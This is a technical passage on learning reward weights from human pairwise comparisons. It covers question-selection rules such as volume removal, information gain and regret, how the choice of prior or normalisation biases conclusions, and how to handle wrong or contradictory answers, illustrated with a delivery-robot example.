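In all of these experiments, the weights were sampled after the comparisons had been made. A designer who can still ask the person questions can also use the sampled weights to choose the next comparison. Each sampled w predicts an answer to a comparison with feature difference d, given by the sign of w·d. If nearly all the samples predict the same answer, asking will probably rule out very little of the region. If they split evenly, either answer will rule out half of it.

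For example, the designer could ask the robot's owner whether avoiding one more unit of harm is worth one unit of time and three units of energy. The feature difference d is (1, −1, −3), and w·d equals 1, 0 and −1 at the three corners of the feasible region. The dividing line therefore runs from the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) to the midpoint of the opposite side and cuts the triangle in half.

### Volume removal

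Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose each question to remove as much of the weight space as possible. In a simulated driving task, their method approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the rule as choosing the question that maximises

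min { E[1 − P(yes | w)], E[1 − P(no | w)] }

where E averages over the sampled weights. If the answers contain no noise, each probability is 0 or 1. The two terms are then the shares of the draws that a yes and a no would remove, and the rule picks the most even split.

Scoring a question takes one dot product per draw. Bıyık and Sadigh use 1,000 draws and 500,000 candidate pairs. With four features, that is two billion multiplications, which the machine assumed earlier can do in well under a second. A thousand independent draws are plenty because they estimate the split with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a question that splits the region 48 to 52 is almost as good as one that halves it.

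Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so these methods choose one question at a time. For volume removal, Bıyık and Sadigh cite a proof that this approach removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. About three times as many questions are enough to guarantee 95 per cent of the volume that the best strategy removes.

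### Why information gain replaced it

When the rule allows for noisy answers, it gives the highest possible score to a useless question, one that compares two identical behaviours. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person chooses each behaviour with probability 1/2 whatever the weights are, so both terms of the formula equal 1/2. No question can score higher, because the two terms, weighted by the chance of each answer, average at most 1/2. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this and concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser tended to get stuck at other, more useful questions.

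They proposed to maximise the information gain instead:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)], with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is large when the draws disagree about the answer. The second is large when even a person with known weights would be close to tossing a coin. With N draws the whole expression becomes

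(1/N) Σ over answers a, Σ over draws w of P(a | w) · log₂ [ N · P(a | w) / Σ over draws w′ of P(a | w′) ]

which takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The robot's question shows how volume removal and information gain differ. Suppose the weights sum to 1 and the owner's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The values of w·d are symmetric around zero, so d = (1, −1, −3) gets the highest possible volume removal score, 1/2. Multiplying d by ten gives the same score, and so does multiplying it by zero, which amounts to comparing two identical deliveries. The information gain is 0.03 bits for the original question, 0.60 bits for the tenfold difference, and zero for the identical deliveries.

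If the answers contain no noise, the second term of the information gain vanishes and both rules pick the most even split, so a designer who samples a polytope gains nothing by switching between them. Either rule can select two behaviours that a person can barely tell apart. The designer should therefore scale up the difference between them until a person can notice it, which leaves the half-space unchanged.

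*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) tested both rules with real users. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged a physical robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also more often preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the result agrees with simulations on four tasks with 100 random reward vectors, where the robot learned faster from information-gain questions.

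The 2019 paper gave a proof that choosing one question at a time is nearly optimal for information gain. The 2021 article says that no such guarantee holds, because the proof needs a property that information gain lacks once each question may depend on earlier answers. It adds that the guarantee for volume removal is little indication of how well the robot learns.

A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit on average, however it is chosen. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* compares this limit with what is possible when a teacher who knows the true weights picks the pairs. Such a teacher can remove three quarters of the region with one comparison, gaining two bits, and in simulations needed about half as many rounds. The robot's owner could not state the weights at the start, so they may not be able to teach that well.

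### Choosing questions without samples

Shi and Knox avoid sampling by asking a question whose dividing surface passes through a centre of the region. Besides the analytic centre, they consider the volumetric centre, which minimises

log det Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ / sᵢ²

where aᵢ is the direction perpendicular to wall i and sᵢ is the slack there. (They print the expression with a minus sign, in which case one has to maximise it.) At this point the ellipsoid of the Dikin walk has its largest volume. Either centre needs O(n log κ) questions, meaning a number that grows at most in proportion to n log κ. Here κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the starting box and ε is the error the designer will accept. The total computing time for the volumetric centre grows as n³ log κ. Shi and Knox recommend the analytic centre when there are few features, and the volumetric centre when each answer is very expensive.

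The number of answers needed must grow in proportion to n. If each answer at best halves the region, narrowing each of the n − 1 free weights to a hundredth of its range takes about 6.6(n − 1) answers, or 126 for twenty features. But the classical theorem behind the method only ensures that the final region cannot contain a ball of radius ε, and a long, thin region meets this condition too. Choosing a centre fixes a point on the cut but not its direction. To shrink the region in every direction, the designer should cut across its longest axis, which they can find from the covariance of the samples.

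The samples also provide a centre of the region of weights that fit the comparisons. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the volume on each side, in any number of dimensions. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unknown how their centres compare with the centroid in practice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use linear programs instead. For each candidate pair, their system EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification) finds the smallest and largest values of w·d over the feasible region, ℓ and u. The pair's score is

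u − ℓ if ℓ < 0 < u, and 0 otherwise

This takes two linear programs per pair and no samples, and it finds disagreements in parts of the region too small for samples to reveal. But it measures how far apart the extremes are and ignores how much of the region lies on each side. Suppose the robot's designer may vary two features by up to one unit each. The difference (0.5, −1, 0) halves the triangle and scores 0.75. The difference (0.99, −1, 0) almost repeats the owner's first comparison, and more than 99 per cent of the feasible weights predict the same answer to it, yet it scores 0.995.

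EARS starts with two language models talking to each other, one playing the person with the goals and the other a facilitator. They turn a description of the task into a short list of features and estimate a rough range for each. EARS then generates behaviours by drawing feature values at random from those ranges, picks the pair with the highest score, gets an answer and repeats. When answers are noisy, it uses an ensemble of ten networks instead of the linear programs.

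Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient and controlling a fleet of automated cars, with two hidden rewards for each task. They measured success by the rank correlation between the learned and hidden rewards over 500 simulated behaviours, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one test, a language model answered EARS's questions using a written description of the goals, and they compared the result with a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. On the two insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.85 against 0.27 and 0.89 against 0.79. It was only slightly ahead on the second pandemic reward (0.74 against 0.68) and the second traffic reward (0.95 against 0.94), and did worse on the first traffic reward.

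When the answers to comparisons were computed from the hidden reward, 1,000 noiseless comparisons gave 0.90 on the second traffic reward, as did 2,000 noisy ones. EARS needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real trajectories. These tests are stronger evidence for using the invented behaviours and the features than for using the disagreement score, because the study did not compare that score with random choice among the same invented pairs.

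The results depended heavily on the choice of features. When EARS used the raw observations of the insulin task as features, its correlations fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the score was then higher for pairs that differed in irrelevant quantities, which the feasible rewards weighted very differently.

### Learning what to do instead of learning the weights

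Uncertainty can be just as irrelevant when every feature matters to the person. The robot's owner must choose between deploying policy A and policy B. If the owner says yes to d = (1, −1, −3), A is certainly better, because its lead over B exceeds w·d by w₃. If the owner says no, B is better under 80 per cent of the remaining weights, so the choice is still open. Asking the owner to compare A and B directly, with a feature difference of (1, −1, −2), splits the region 60 to 40 and gives 0.97 bits instead of 1, but either answer settles the choice.

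A designer can put a value on each question. After the answer, a risk-neutral owner deploys the policy that is best at the centroid of the weights that remain. If a share p of the draws predicts yes, and w̄₁ and w̄₀ are the averages of the draws that predict yes and no, the question raises the expected value by

p · max over π of w̄₁·Φ(π) + (1 − p) · max over π of w̄₀·Φ(π) − max over π of w̄·Φ(π)

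The samples supply every quantity in this formula except the policies. For A and B alone, three questions compare as follows.

| Feature difference | Bits | A better after yes | A better after no | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, −5) | 1 | 75% | 45% | 0 |
| (1, −1, −3) | 1 | 100% | 20% | 0.083 |
| (1, −1, −2) | 0.97 | 100% | 0% | 0.089 |

The first two questions both halve the region with cuts through its centroid, so volume removal, noiseless information gain and a centre cut rank them equally. But an owner who will ask only one question gains nothing from (0, 2, −5), because A is at least as good as B on average after either answer. The question (1, −1, −3) achieves 94 per cent of the direct question's gain, since it leaves the choice undecided only where A's lead is at most 1/6. If policy C is also available, B is never the best, and comparing A with C settles the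 choice.

Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that the aim of reinforcement learning is to find a good policy rather than to copy the reward accurately. His method, Information Directed Reward Learning, chooses questions that help find a good policy, and he reports that it clearly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and robot control. It works with any Bayesian model of the reward and with other kinds of feedback besides comparisons.

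According to the software library paper *APReL* (2021), Wilde, Kulić and Smith score each possible question by regret. They take pairs of plausible weight vectors, find the best behaviour for each vector, and show the person the pair of behaviours with the largest regret when one vector's best behaviour is scored with the other vector's weights. For the robot with all three policies, the method would ask the person to compare A and C.

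These methods need much more computation when the policies are not on a short list. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) acknowledges that targeting uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal, but notes that the regret method relies on an efficient way to find the best policy for any reward. Scoring a question by its value takes two rounds of planning, one for each possible answer, while checking how evenly it splits the samples takes only dot products. One compromise is to shortlist questions using the dot products and plan only for those. If the robot will later face choices that nobody can list yet, it is better to learn the weights themselves, as in the heart-allocation project.

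The aim also determines when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when the result is negative for every question. If answers are noiseless and any question can be asked, some question always halves the region, so the questions never end under this rule if the penalty is below one bit. Stopping when the next question has no value can be too early, since a question with no value on its own may make a later one useful. It is safer to compare the penalty for asking with the average regret of the current choice, which is an upper bound on the total value of all further questions.

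### Difficult questions, impossible behaviours and waiting

An even split tends to produce difficult questions, because weights in the middle of the region give the two options nearly equal reward. To address this, Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations. They also test a scoring term that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others. EARS allows only two features to differ, which is meant to make pairs easier to judge. This rules out (1, −1, −3) but allows (1, −2, 0), which also halves the robot's triangle. Difficulty matters less for a direct question about two policies. If the owner hesitates because A and B are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing.

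The ideal question may also describe something that cannot happen, since there may be no pair of real deliveries that differs by exactly (1, −1, −3). Shi and Knox construct behaviours to fit the cut they want. They see this as an advantage because they can round the numbers and keep the options close to what a person knows. Rounding loses little information, as a 45 to 55 split is still worth 0.99 bits. They also like that no answer can conflict with earlier ones, though this means a mistake never shows up as a contradiction. It is not yet known whether people can judge impossible behaviours sensibly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who had no human participants, say that this needs a user study. Choosing from pairs that a simulator has produced avoids the problem but gives a less even split.

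People also have to wait while the program works. In another of the 2021 studies, 15 people trained a robot arm with one demonstration and 15 questions, or with five demonstrations. They preferred the robot that had asked questions, but did not find that system easier to use, and several complained about the roughly 45-second wait before each question. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration, depending on the task.

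Asking in batches shortens the wait and lets several people with shared preferences answer at once. But the ten best questions are often near copies of each other. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, calculate that finding the best ten among 200 candidates would require scoring about 2 × 10¹⁶ batches. They instead use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two questions with equal information gain and similarity S, the probability is proportional to 1 − S², so a pair with similarity 0.9 is about a fifth as likely as an unrelated pair. Their program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that most raises this probability. They report that it learned better than their simpler methods, such as taking one question from each cluster.

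When answers are noiseless, each sample determines the answer to every question in a batch, and the entropy of these lists of answers is the batch's information gain. For the robot, the questions (1, −1, −3) and (0, 2, −5) together divide the triangle into two parts of one third each and two of one sixth each, which gives 1.92 bits. Choosing the second question after hearing the first answer would give 2 bits, and asking the same question twice would give 1.

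## Why a uniform distribution over weights is not neutral

The question (1, −1, −3) halves the robot's triangle only because the weights have to sum to 1. If each weight can instead be anything from 0 to 1, three quarters of the weights that fit the same two answers from the owner predict a no. The designer chose the normalisation for convenience, and it affects every share, average and bit of information computed from the samples.

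### One region, three answers

Policy B beats policy A where w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃ is negative, which is 40 per cent of the feasible region on the simplex.

In the unit box, the feasible weights satisfy 1 ≥ w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. They fill a pyramid with its tip at the origin and its base on the plane w₁ = 1, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Which policy wins depends only on the direction of w, so each policy's share of the volume equals its share of the base. A's lead at the three corners is 1, 0 and −2, so the policies tie along the line from (1, 1, 0) to the point one third of the way from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). A wins on one third of the base and B on two thirds, or 67 per cent.

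On the unit sphere the region is a curved triangle. Its area is proportional to its excess, the amount by which its angles add up to more than 180 degrees. The whole region has angles of 45, 90 and 60 degrees, an excess of 15 degrees. The part where A wins has angles of 45, 35.3 and 106.8 degrees, an excess of 7.0 degrees. A therefore has 47 per cent of the area and B has 53 per cent. The unit ball gives the same shares, because it contains an equal length of every ray.

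| | Simplex | Sphere | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share where B beats A | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| Average weights, rescaled to sum to 1 | (0.61, 0.28, 0.11) | (0.55, 0.31, 0.14) | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) |
| A's average lead over B, before rescaling | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Best on average of A, B and C | A | C | C |

A risk-neutral owner needs only the average weights to choose a policy, but the average depends on the normalisation too. The average on the simplex favours A over B, while the average in the box, (3/4, 1/2, 1/4), favours B.

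The reason is a change of variables. The linear maps used with hit-and-run keep uniform draws uniform, but rescaling weights to sum to 1 does not. It divides each vector by its own sum, so it stretches some parts of the region more than others. For a point w on the simplex, let ρ(w) be the largest number by which one can multiply w without leaving the box or ball. The rays through a small patch around w fill a volume proportional to the patch's area times ρ(w)ⁿ. Uniform draws from the larger set, once rescaled, therefore have a density on the simplex proportional to

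ρ(w)ⁿ, with ρ(w) = 1/max wᵢ for the box and ρ(w) = 1/|w| for the ball

With three features, the box makes weights near (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) 27 times as dense as weights near (1, 0, 0), and the ball makes them 5.2 times as dense. B does best when the weights are nearly equal, so both the box and the ball favor it.

Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, describe this effect for two weights. When they drew values evenly from 0 to 1, paired them and rescaled each pair, the results clustered around 0.5. By the formula above, the density at 0.5 is four times the density at either end.

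Decision analysts use these two distributions to model how people express importance. In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) use uniform draws from the simplex to simulate a person who divides a fixed total, such as 100 points, among the criteria. They use rescaled draws from the box to simulate a person who gives each criterion any score they like and leaves the rescaling to the analyst.

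Two old formulas for turning a ranking into weights correspond to the averages of these distributions. The rank order centroid gives the criterion in place i the weight (1/n)(1/i + … + 1/n). For three features, the weights are (11/18, 5/18, 2/18), which is the centroid of the robot's triangle. The rank sum makes each weight proportional to n + 1 − i, which gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), the rescaled average of the box. For the same ranking, A scores higher than B with the rank order centroid weights, but lower with the rank sum weights.

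The choice also affects how well a method appears to work. In simulations with three criteria and three options, Lakmayer and Danielson tested a rule that puts all the weight on the top-ranked criterion. It found the best option in 86.8 per cent of cases when the true weights came from the simplex, but in 77.7 per cent when they came from the box.

### Units and the list of features

Changing a feature's units has the same effect. If the designer records harm in units a tenth as large, every delivery's harm total becomes ten times as large, so a weight one tenth as large expresses the same preference. But a uniform distribution over the new weights still treats a unit of harm like a unit of time or energy, even though that unit now represents less harm. Using this distribution therefore amounts to assuming that the owner cares more about harm.

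If the designer multiplies the harm feature by k and again makes the weights sum to 1, A beats B in a share

(1 + 2k) / (3 + 2k)

of the region. This is 60 per cent for the original units, 91 per cent for k = 10 and 37.5 per cent for k = 1/10. By choosing the unit of harm, a designer can obtain any share between one third and 1 without asking the owner anything. One could fix the units by dividing each feature by its range over a reference set of behaviours. The prior then depends on that set, and adding one unusually harmful delivery to it would change the result.

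The list of features matters as well. With three features on the simplex, each has an expected weight of 1/3. If a designer lists one of them twice, perhaps under two names, each of the four weights has an expected value of 1/4, and the duplicated feature's expected total rises to 1/2, even though the list still describes the same reward functions. In the robot example, the effect persists after the owner's two answers. B's share against A falls from 40 to 31 per cent if harm is listed twice, and rises to 64 per cent if energy is. Exact copies are easy to find, but real feature lists more often contain near-copies, such as the number of collisions and the cost of repairs.

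Long lists cause a different problem. The part of the simplex where a given weight exceeds one half is a copy of the whole simplex at half the size, so its share of the volume is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Two weights can't both exceed one half, so the share in which any one feature has more than half the weight is

n / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This share is 75 per cent for three features, 2 per cent for ten and 0.004 per cent for twenty. In the box it is 1/(n − 1)!, or about one in 363,000 for ten features. A uniform distribution over ten weights therefore nearly excludes people who care mainly about one thing, such as safety, before they have answered any questions.

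The designer could correct this with one direct comparison, asking whether one more unit of safety is worth losing one unit of each of the other nine features. If answers are noise-free, a yes removes every weight vector in which safety has less than half the weight. But a designer who chooses questions by information gain may never ask this one. Before any comparisons, only one in 512 weight vectors drawn uniformly from the simplex implies a yes, so the question's estimated information gain is just 0.02 bits.

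The Dirichlet distribution gives a designer some control over both problems. Its density on the simplex is proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1) · … · wₙ^(αₙ−1)

Williams and Cai explain how the α parameters shape a Dirichlet distribution. If every α is 1, the distribution is uniform. Larger values move the draws towards the centre, and smaller values move them towards the edges and corners. With ten features and every α equal to 0.1, one feature has more than half the weight in about 77 per cent of draws. If two features are identical, setting α to 1/2 for each of them and to 1 for the others gives the pair's total weight exactly the distribution that a single feature would have had. Hit-and-run can also sample from a Dirichlet distribution restricted to the feasible weights, but the designer still has to justify the values of α, including the value 1.

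### A prior over rewards is also a prior over policies

Evenly spread weights may not produce evenly spread behaviour. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues computed a vehicle's best path at evenly spaced trade-offs between length and discomfort, and many of the paths were nearly the same (*Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, 2022).

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform distribution over rewards can favour some policies over others. Their proof uses an environment with two states. In the first, a robot can stay or move to the second. In the second, it has two actions, both of which keep it there. The reward for each of the four actions is uniform between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is close to 1, so only the reward that the robot collects forever matters.

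The probability that the first room's reward is higher than both rewards in the second room, making it best to stay, is 1/3. A policy must also say what the robot would do in the second room, so two policies stay, and each is optimal with probability 1/6. The two policies that leave are each optimal with probability 1/3. If the distribution were neutral between policies, each of the four would have probability 1/4. Leaving has an advantage because the second room has two rewards, either of which could be the highest.

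The bias can be more extreme when the reward depends only on the room. In another of their examples, the robot can stay or switch in either room. Always switching is optimal only if the two rooms have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero. Lazzati and Metelli also show that, for experts who act optimally, the bias averages out if the environment's transition probabilities are uniformly random, but this is little help to a designer working with one particular building.

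Their remedy is to put limits on values and losses instead of rewards. If policy π is optimal, one can write any reward as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − g(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of state s, s′ is the next state, and g(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and then returning to π. The loss is zero for π's own action and at least zero for the others. Each reward that makes π optimal corresponds to exactly one choice of V and g. The map from V and g to r is linear, and it multiplies volumes by

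D = |det(I − γP)|

where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under π.

Lazzati and Metelli let each loss range from 0 to a constant C₂, and each value range from −C₁ · D^(−1/S) to C₁ · D^(−1/S), where S is the number of states. The limits on the S values contribute a factor of 1/D to the volume, which cancels the D from the map. Every deterministic policy therefore has the same volume of rewards that make it optimal. In the two-room example, each of the four policies gets 1/4.

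This prior depends on the environment, which would be strange if it described what a person values. Lazzati and Metelli say they use it as a mathematical tool for giving the policies equal weight, and do not assume that anyone's reward was drawn from it. The prior also moves the problem of duplicates from features to actions. If a state has two actions and the designer lists one of them twice, that action's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

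They warn that the equality may fail in a new environment. Suppose both actions in the first room originally keep the robot there, but in the new environment the second action leads to the other room. The prior gave the two actions equal shares in the original environment. In the new one, with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, staying is best under only one third of the rewards. This is a serious limitation because people learn rewards largely to use them in new environments.

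### Doing without a prior

Worst-case methods assign no probabilities to the weights. Botros and colleagues, for example, replace evenly spaced weights with a small set chosen for coverage. At each step, they look for the weight vector with the largest regret when the only paths available are those that are best for vectors already in the set, and they add it to the set. Finding this vector exactly is difficult, so they use a linear program to maximise an upper bound on the regret. The method clearly outperformed evenly spaced weights on several robot planning problems.

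Such methods still depend on the normalisation because they compare losses at different weight vectors. A longer vector makes every loss larger. On the simplex, the minimax-regret policy for the delivery robot is A, whose largest regret is 0.7, compared with 0.9 for C. In the box, equal weights can be as large as (1, 1, 1), where A is worse than C by 2.1. C's largest regret is still 0.9, so C is now the minimax-regret policy. Lazzati and Metelli raise this objection to a worst-case method that restricts the rewards to a box. It isn't clear what bias the box introduces compared with another bound.

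### Priors from people

A designer could instead fit the prior to the weights of earlier users. Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight formulas for turning a ranking into weights with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in practice. The rank order centroid, which does well in simulation studies, did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal method came closest on average, and the rank sum also generally did better than the centroid. The sum reciprocal method makes the weight for place i proportional to

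1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n

For the robot this gives (0.52, 0.30, 0.17), and B leads A by 0.13.

This is evidence against treating the simplex centroid as a typical person's weights, but it doesn't settle which prior the robot should use. The formulas estimate swing weights, which value a change across a feature's whole range, from worst to best, instead of a change of one unit. They apply here only if the designer has chosen the units to match. A prior also has to represent how much people's weights differ, and a formula that is right on average doesn't provide that.

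The person's own answers can also shape the distribution. SMAA usually gives every compatible weight vector the same probability, but Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that this need not be right. Their method first finds a reference weight vector from the person's comparisons. It then makes sampled vectors less probable the farther they are from the reference, choosing the rate of decrease that makes the stated preferences most probable. But if all the samples satisfy all the comparisons, as in the robot's triangle, every distribution over them makes those preferences certain, so the comparisons give no reason to prefer one rate to another.

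Less certain statements are more useful here. A 2016 method by Corrente and colleagues lets people state that they have some tendency to prefer one option. It uses a linear program to find probabilities that give the weights agreeing with this tendency more total probability than those that disagree. The solution is not unique, and it can give neighbouring weight vectors very different probabilities. Arcidiacono and colleagues build on this method and use distance to avoid such differences.

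Suppose the robot's owner leans towards a yes on (1, −1, −3). Then the weights that predict a yes must have more than half of the probability. A beats B under all of these weights, so A is more likely to be the better policy, whatever the normalisation. A hesitant answer is therefore enough to establish which policy is more likely to be better, while the uniform distributions give conflicting results.

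### Repeating the analysis

A designer who has no data on earlier users can at least check how much the choice matters, usually without drawing new samples. To convert simplex draws into box draws, the designer counts each draw in proportion to ρ(w)ⁿ, which is 1/w₁³ for the robot. The effective sample size, computed as in the hospital study, is two thirds of the number of draws, so 9,200 draws are equivalent to about 6,100. With twenty features, however, if one draw's largest weight is half another's, it counts about a million times as much, so it is better to run hit-and-run again in the box.

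More comparisons can make the normalisations give similar distributions. The factor of 27 between the densities at two corners of the robot's triangle comes from a harm weight that ranges from 1/3 to 1. If further answers narrowed that range to between 0.55 and 0.60, the factor would fall to 1.3. With twenty features, the same narrowing of the largest weight would leave a factor of 5.7, so longer feature lists need much tighter constraints. The prior always affects the result in directions that no comparison constrains.

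Some conclusions, such as that C is necessarily preferred to B, do not depend on the prior. Rescaling the weights, changing the units or duplicating a feature cannot reverse them, provided the designer converts the owner's answers in the same way. The linear program that tests for such a preference needs a normalisation to fix the size of its bound, but the bound has the same sign on the simplex and the sphere.

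One policy beats another on average under every prior that respects the owner's answers exactly when it beats the other at every point in the feasible region. The region is convex, so the average of any such prior lies inside it, and every point in the region is the average of some such prior, for instance one concentrated at that point. For the robot, this rules out B when C is available. It doesn't decide between A and C, since a risk-neutral owner could arrive at either by choosing a suitable prior.

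*As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) advises analysts to distinguish necessary from possible preferences, because choosing any single model is to some extent arbitrary. Choosing a single prior is arbitrary in the same way. The paper also advises analysts to discuss with the decision maker the reference points that divide each criterion's scale, since the decision maker has to accept them as meaningful. A designer could likewise discuss units and normalisations with the robot's owner. The owner may have no opinion about whether the weights should lie in a simplex or a box, but can probably say whether one unit of harm, as the designer has defined it, is a scratched parcel or an injured pedestrian.

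## Wrong and contradictory answers

The simplex, the box and the sphere spread probability differently over the weights that fit the owner's answers, but all three give zero probability to weights that contradict even one answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state as a lemma in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that a single false answer removes the true reward, and that later answers cannot restore it because they can only shrink the region of allowed weights.

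Suppose the robot owner's true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so that policy B is better than policy A by 0.2. The designer asks whether avoiding one more unit of harm is worth one unit of time and three of energy. The true answer is no, since w·d = −0.4, but the owner misreads the question and says yes. This answer leaves half of the triangle, and A is at least as good as B everywhere in that half. The samples, the centroid and the worst-case linear program now all rank A above B, so the designer becomes more confident in the worse policy.

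If each answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the true weights fit all of 20 answers with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Real error rates may be higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same reply in 68 per cent of the 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one reply much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

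If a person errs with probability e each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68 per cent agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20 per cent. At that rate, the true weights remain in the region after 20 comparisons about 1 per cent of the time. The error rate is probably an overestimate, because a repeat answer of "about the same" counted as a disagreement, and it is uncertain because the sample was only ten people. It may be higher for questions that halve the region, since these tend to produce slight preferences, which were the least stable.

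### Why a non-empty region proves little

Suppose one answer is wrong and all the others are right. If the others already imply the correct answer, the wrong one contradicts them and the region becomes empty. If the correct answer would have added a new boundary to the region, the wrong one keeps the part on the other side of that boundary, which is not empty. Mistakes therefore go unnoticed exactly when the question would have narrowed the region. Repeating some old questions would reveal the error rate, although repeated questions add no information in a noiseless model.

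Even random answers often fit some set of weights. The comparisons' hyperplanes divide the space of weights into regions, one for each pattern of answers that some w can satisfy. Cover's function counting theorem counts them. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, retrace the argument. A new hyperplane cuts some of the existing regions in two. The number it cuts equals the number of regions that the old hyperplanes mark out on the new one, which has one dimension fewer. With N comparisons and n features, this gives

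C(N + 1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n − 1)

and, starting from C(1, n) = 2,

C(N, n) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

The formula holds if any n of the difference vectors are linearly independent. Weights exist for all 2ᴺ possible sets of answers up to N = n, and for exactly half of them at N = 2n. With 20 features, 40 answers chosen by coin toss have an even chance of leaving a non-empty region. With 60 answers the chance is about 0.5 per cent, so a region that is still non-empty shows that the answers follow some pattern. According to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), an average of 2n random answers can be satisfied before the first contradiction, and the transition from satisfiable to contradictory answers becomes sharper as n grows.

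Requiring non-negative weights adds n more half-spaces. If each feature is equally likely to favour either behaviour, this has the same effect as n extra comparisons, and the even chance comes at N = n, which is three answers for the robot. Rankings can be even easier to fit. The 12 Atari plays have so few independent differences that weights on 64 features can almost certainly reproduce any order, including a shuffled one.

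### Removing or relaxing constraints

The robot's owner has said that harm matters more than time, and time more than energy. Suppose they also say that they would rather save one unit of energy than avoid one unit of harm. The three answers form a cycle, and only the point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfies all of them, by making each comparison a tie. The conflict can be detected with the maximum-margin linear program, because no positive margin is possible. Arcidiacono and colleagues recommend looking for several smallest sets of answers whose removal resolves the conflict, and letting the person withdraw the answers they are least sure of.

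The owner should decide which answer to withdraw, because several choices may remove equally few answers. Here, removing any one of the three resolves the contradiction. If the owner withdraws the newest answer, A beats B in 60 per cent of the region. If they withdraw either of the others, energy outweighs harm and B wins everywhere.

Finding the smallest set of answers to remove is also hard, because the problem is NP-hard. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) works with irreducible infeasible subsystems, which are contradictory sets of answers that become consistent when any one answer is removed. The designer has to remove at least one answer from every such set, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) notes that exact algorithms handle only fairly small cases. Heuristics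 remove answers one at a time until the rest are consistent. All of these algorithms act only on mistakes that cause contradictions, and they may remove a correct answer and keep a wrong one.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a less drastic repair for language models. When answers form a cycle, the repair corrects or down-weights the ones that conflict with a trusted reward model, so it works only to the extent that this model is right.

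Slack variables avoid the search. The designer lets answer k fail by an amount ξₖ ≥ 0 and solves a linear program:

minimise Σ ξₖ subject to w·dₖ ≥ −ξₖ for every k

In the robot's cycle, the total slack is the largest weight minus the smallest, so the solution is three equal weights, and B leads by 2/3. In effect, the program treats the contradiction as indifference. The designer can keep a region instead of a point by accepting all weights whose total slack is at most some allowance. That region is still a polytope, so hit-and-run can sample it. But nobody knows the right allowance, and a mistake about two very different behaviours can use up more of it than a mistake about two similar ones.

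### Voting over batches

Xie and colleagues count mistakes instead of measuring them. Their method, Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, collects answers in batches of N and keeps every reward that agrees with at least

⌊(1 − γ)N⌋

of them, where γ is the largest share of wrong answers that the designer expects in any batch. The true reward is certain to survive if no batch exceeds that share. With an error rate of 5 per cent and two batches of ten, allowing one mistake per batch raises the true weights' chance of survival from 36 to 84 per cent.

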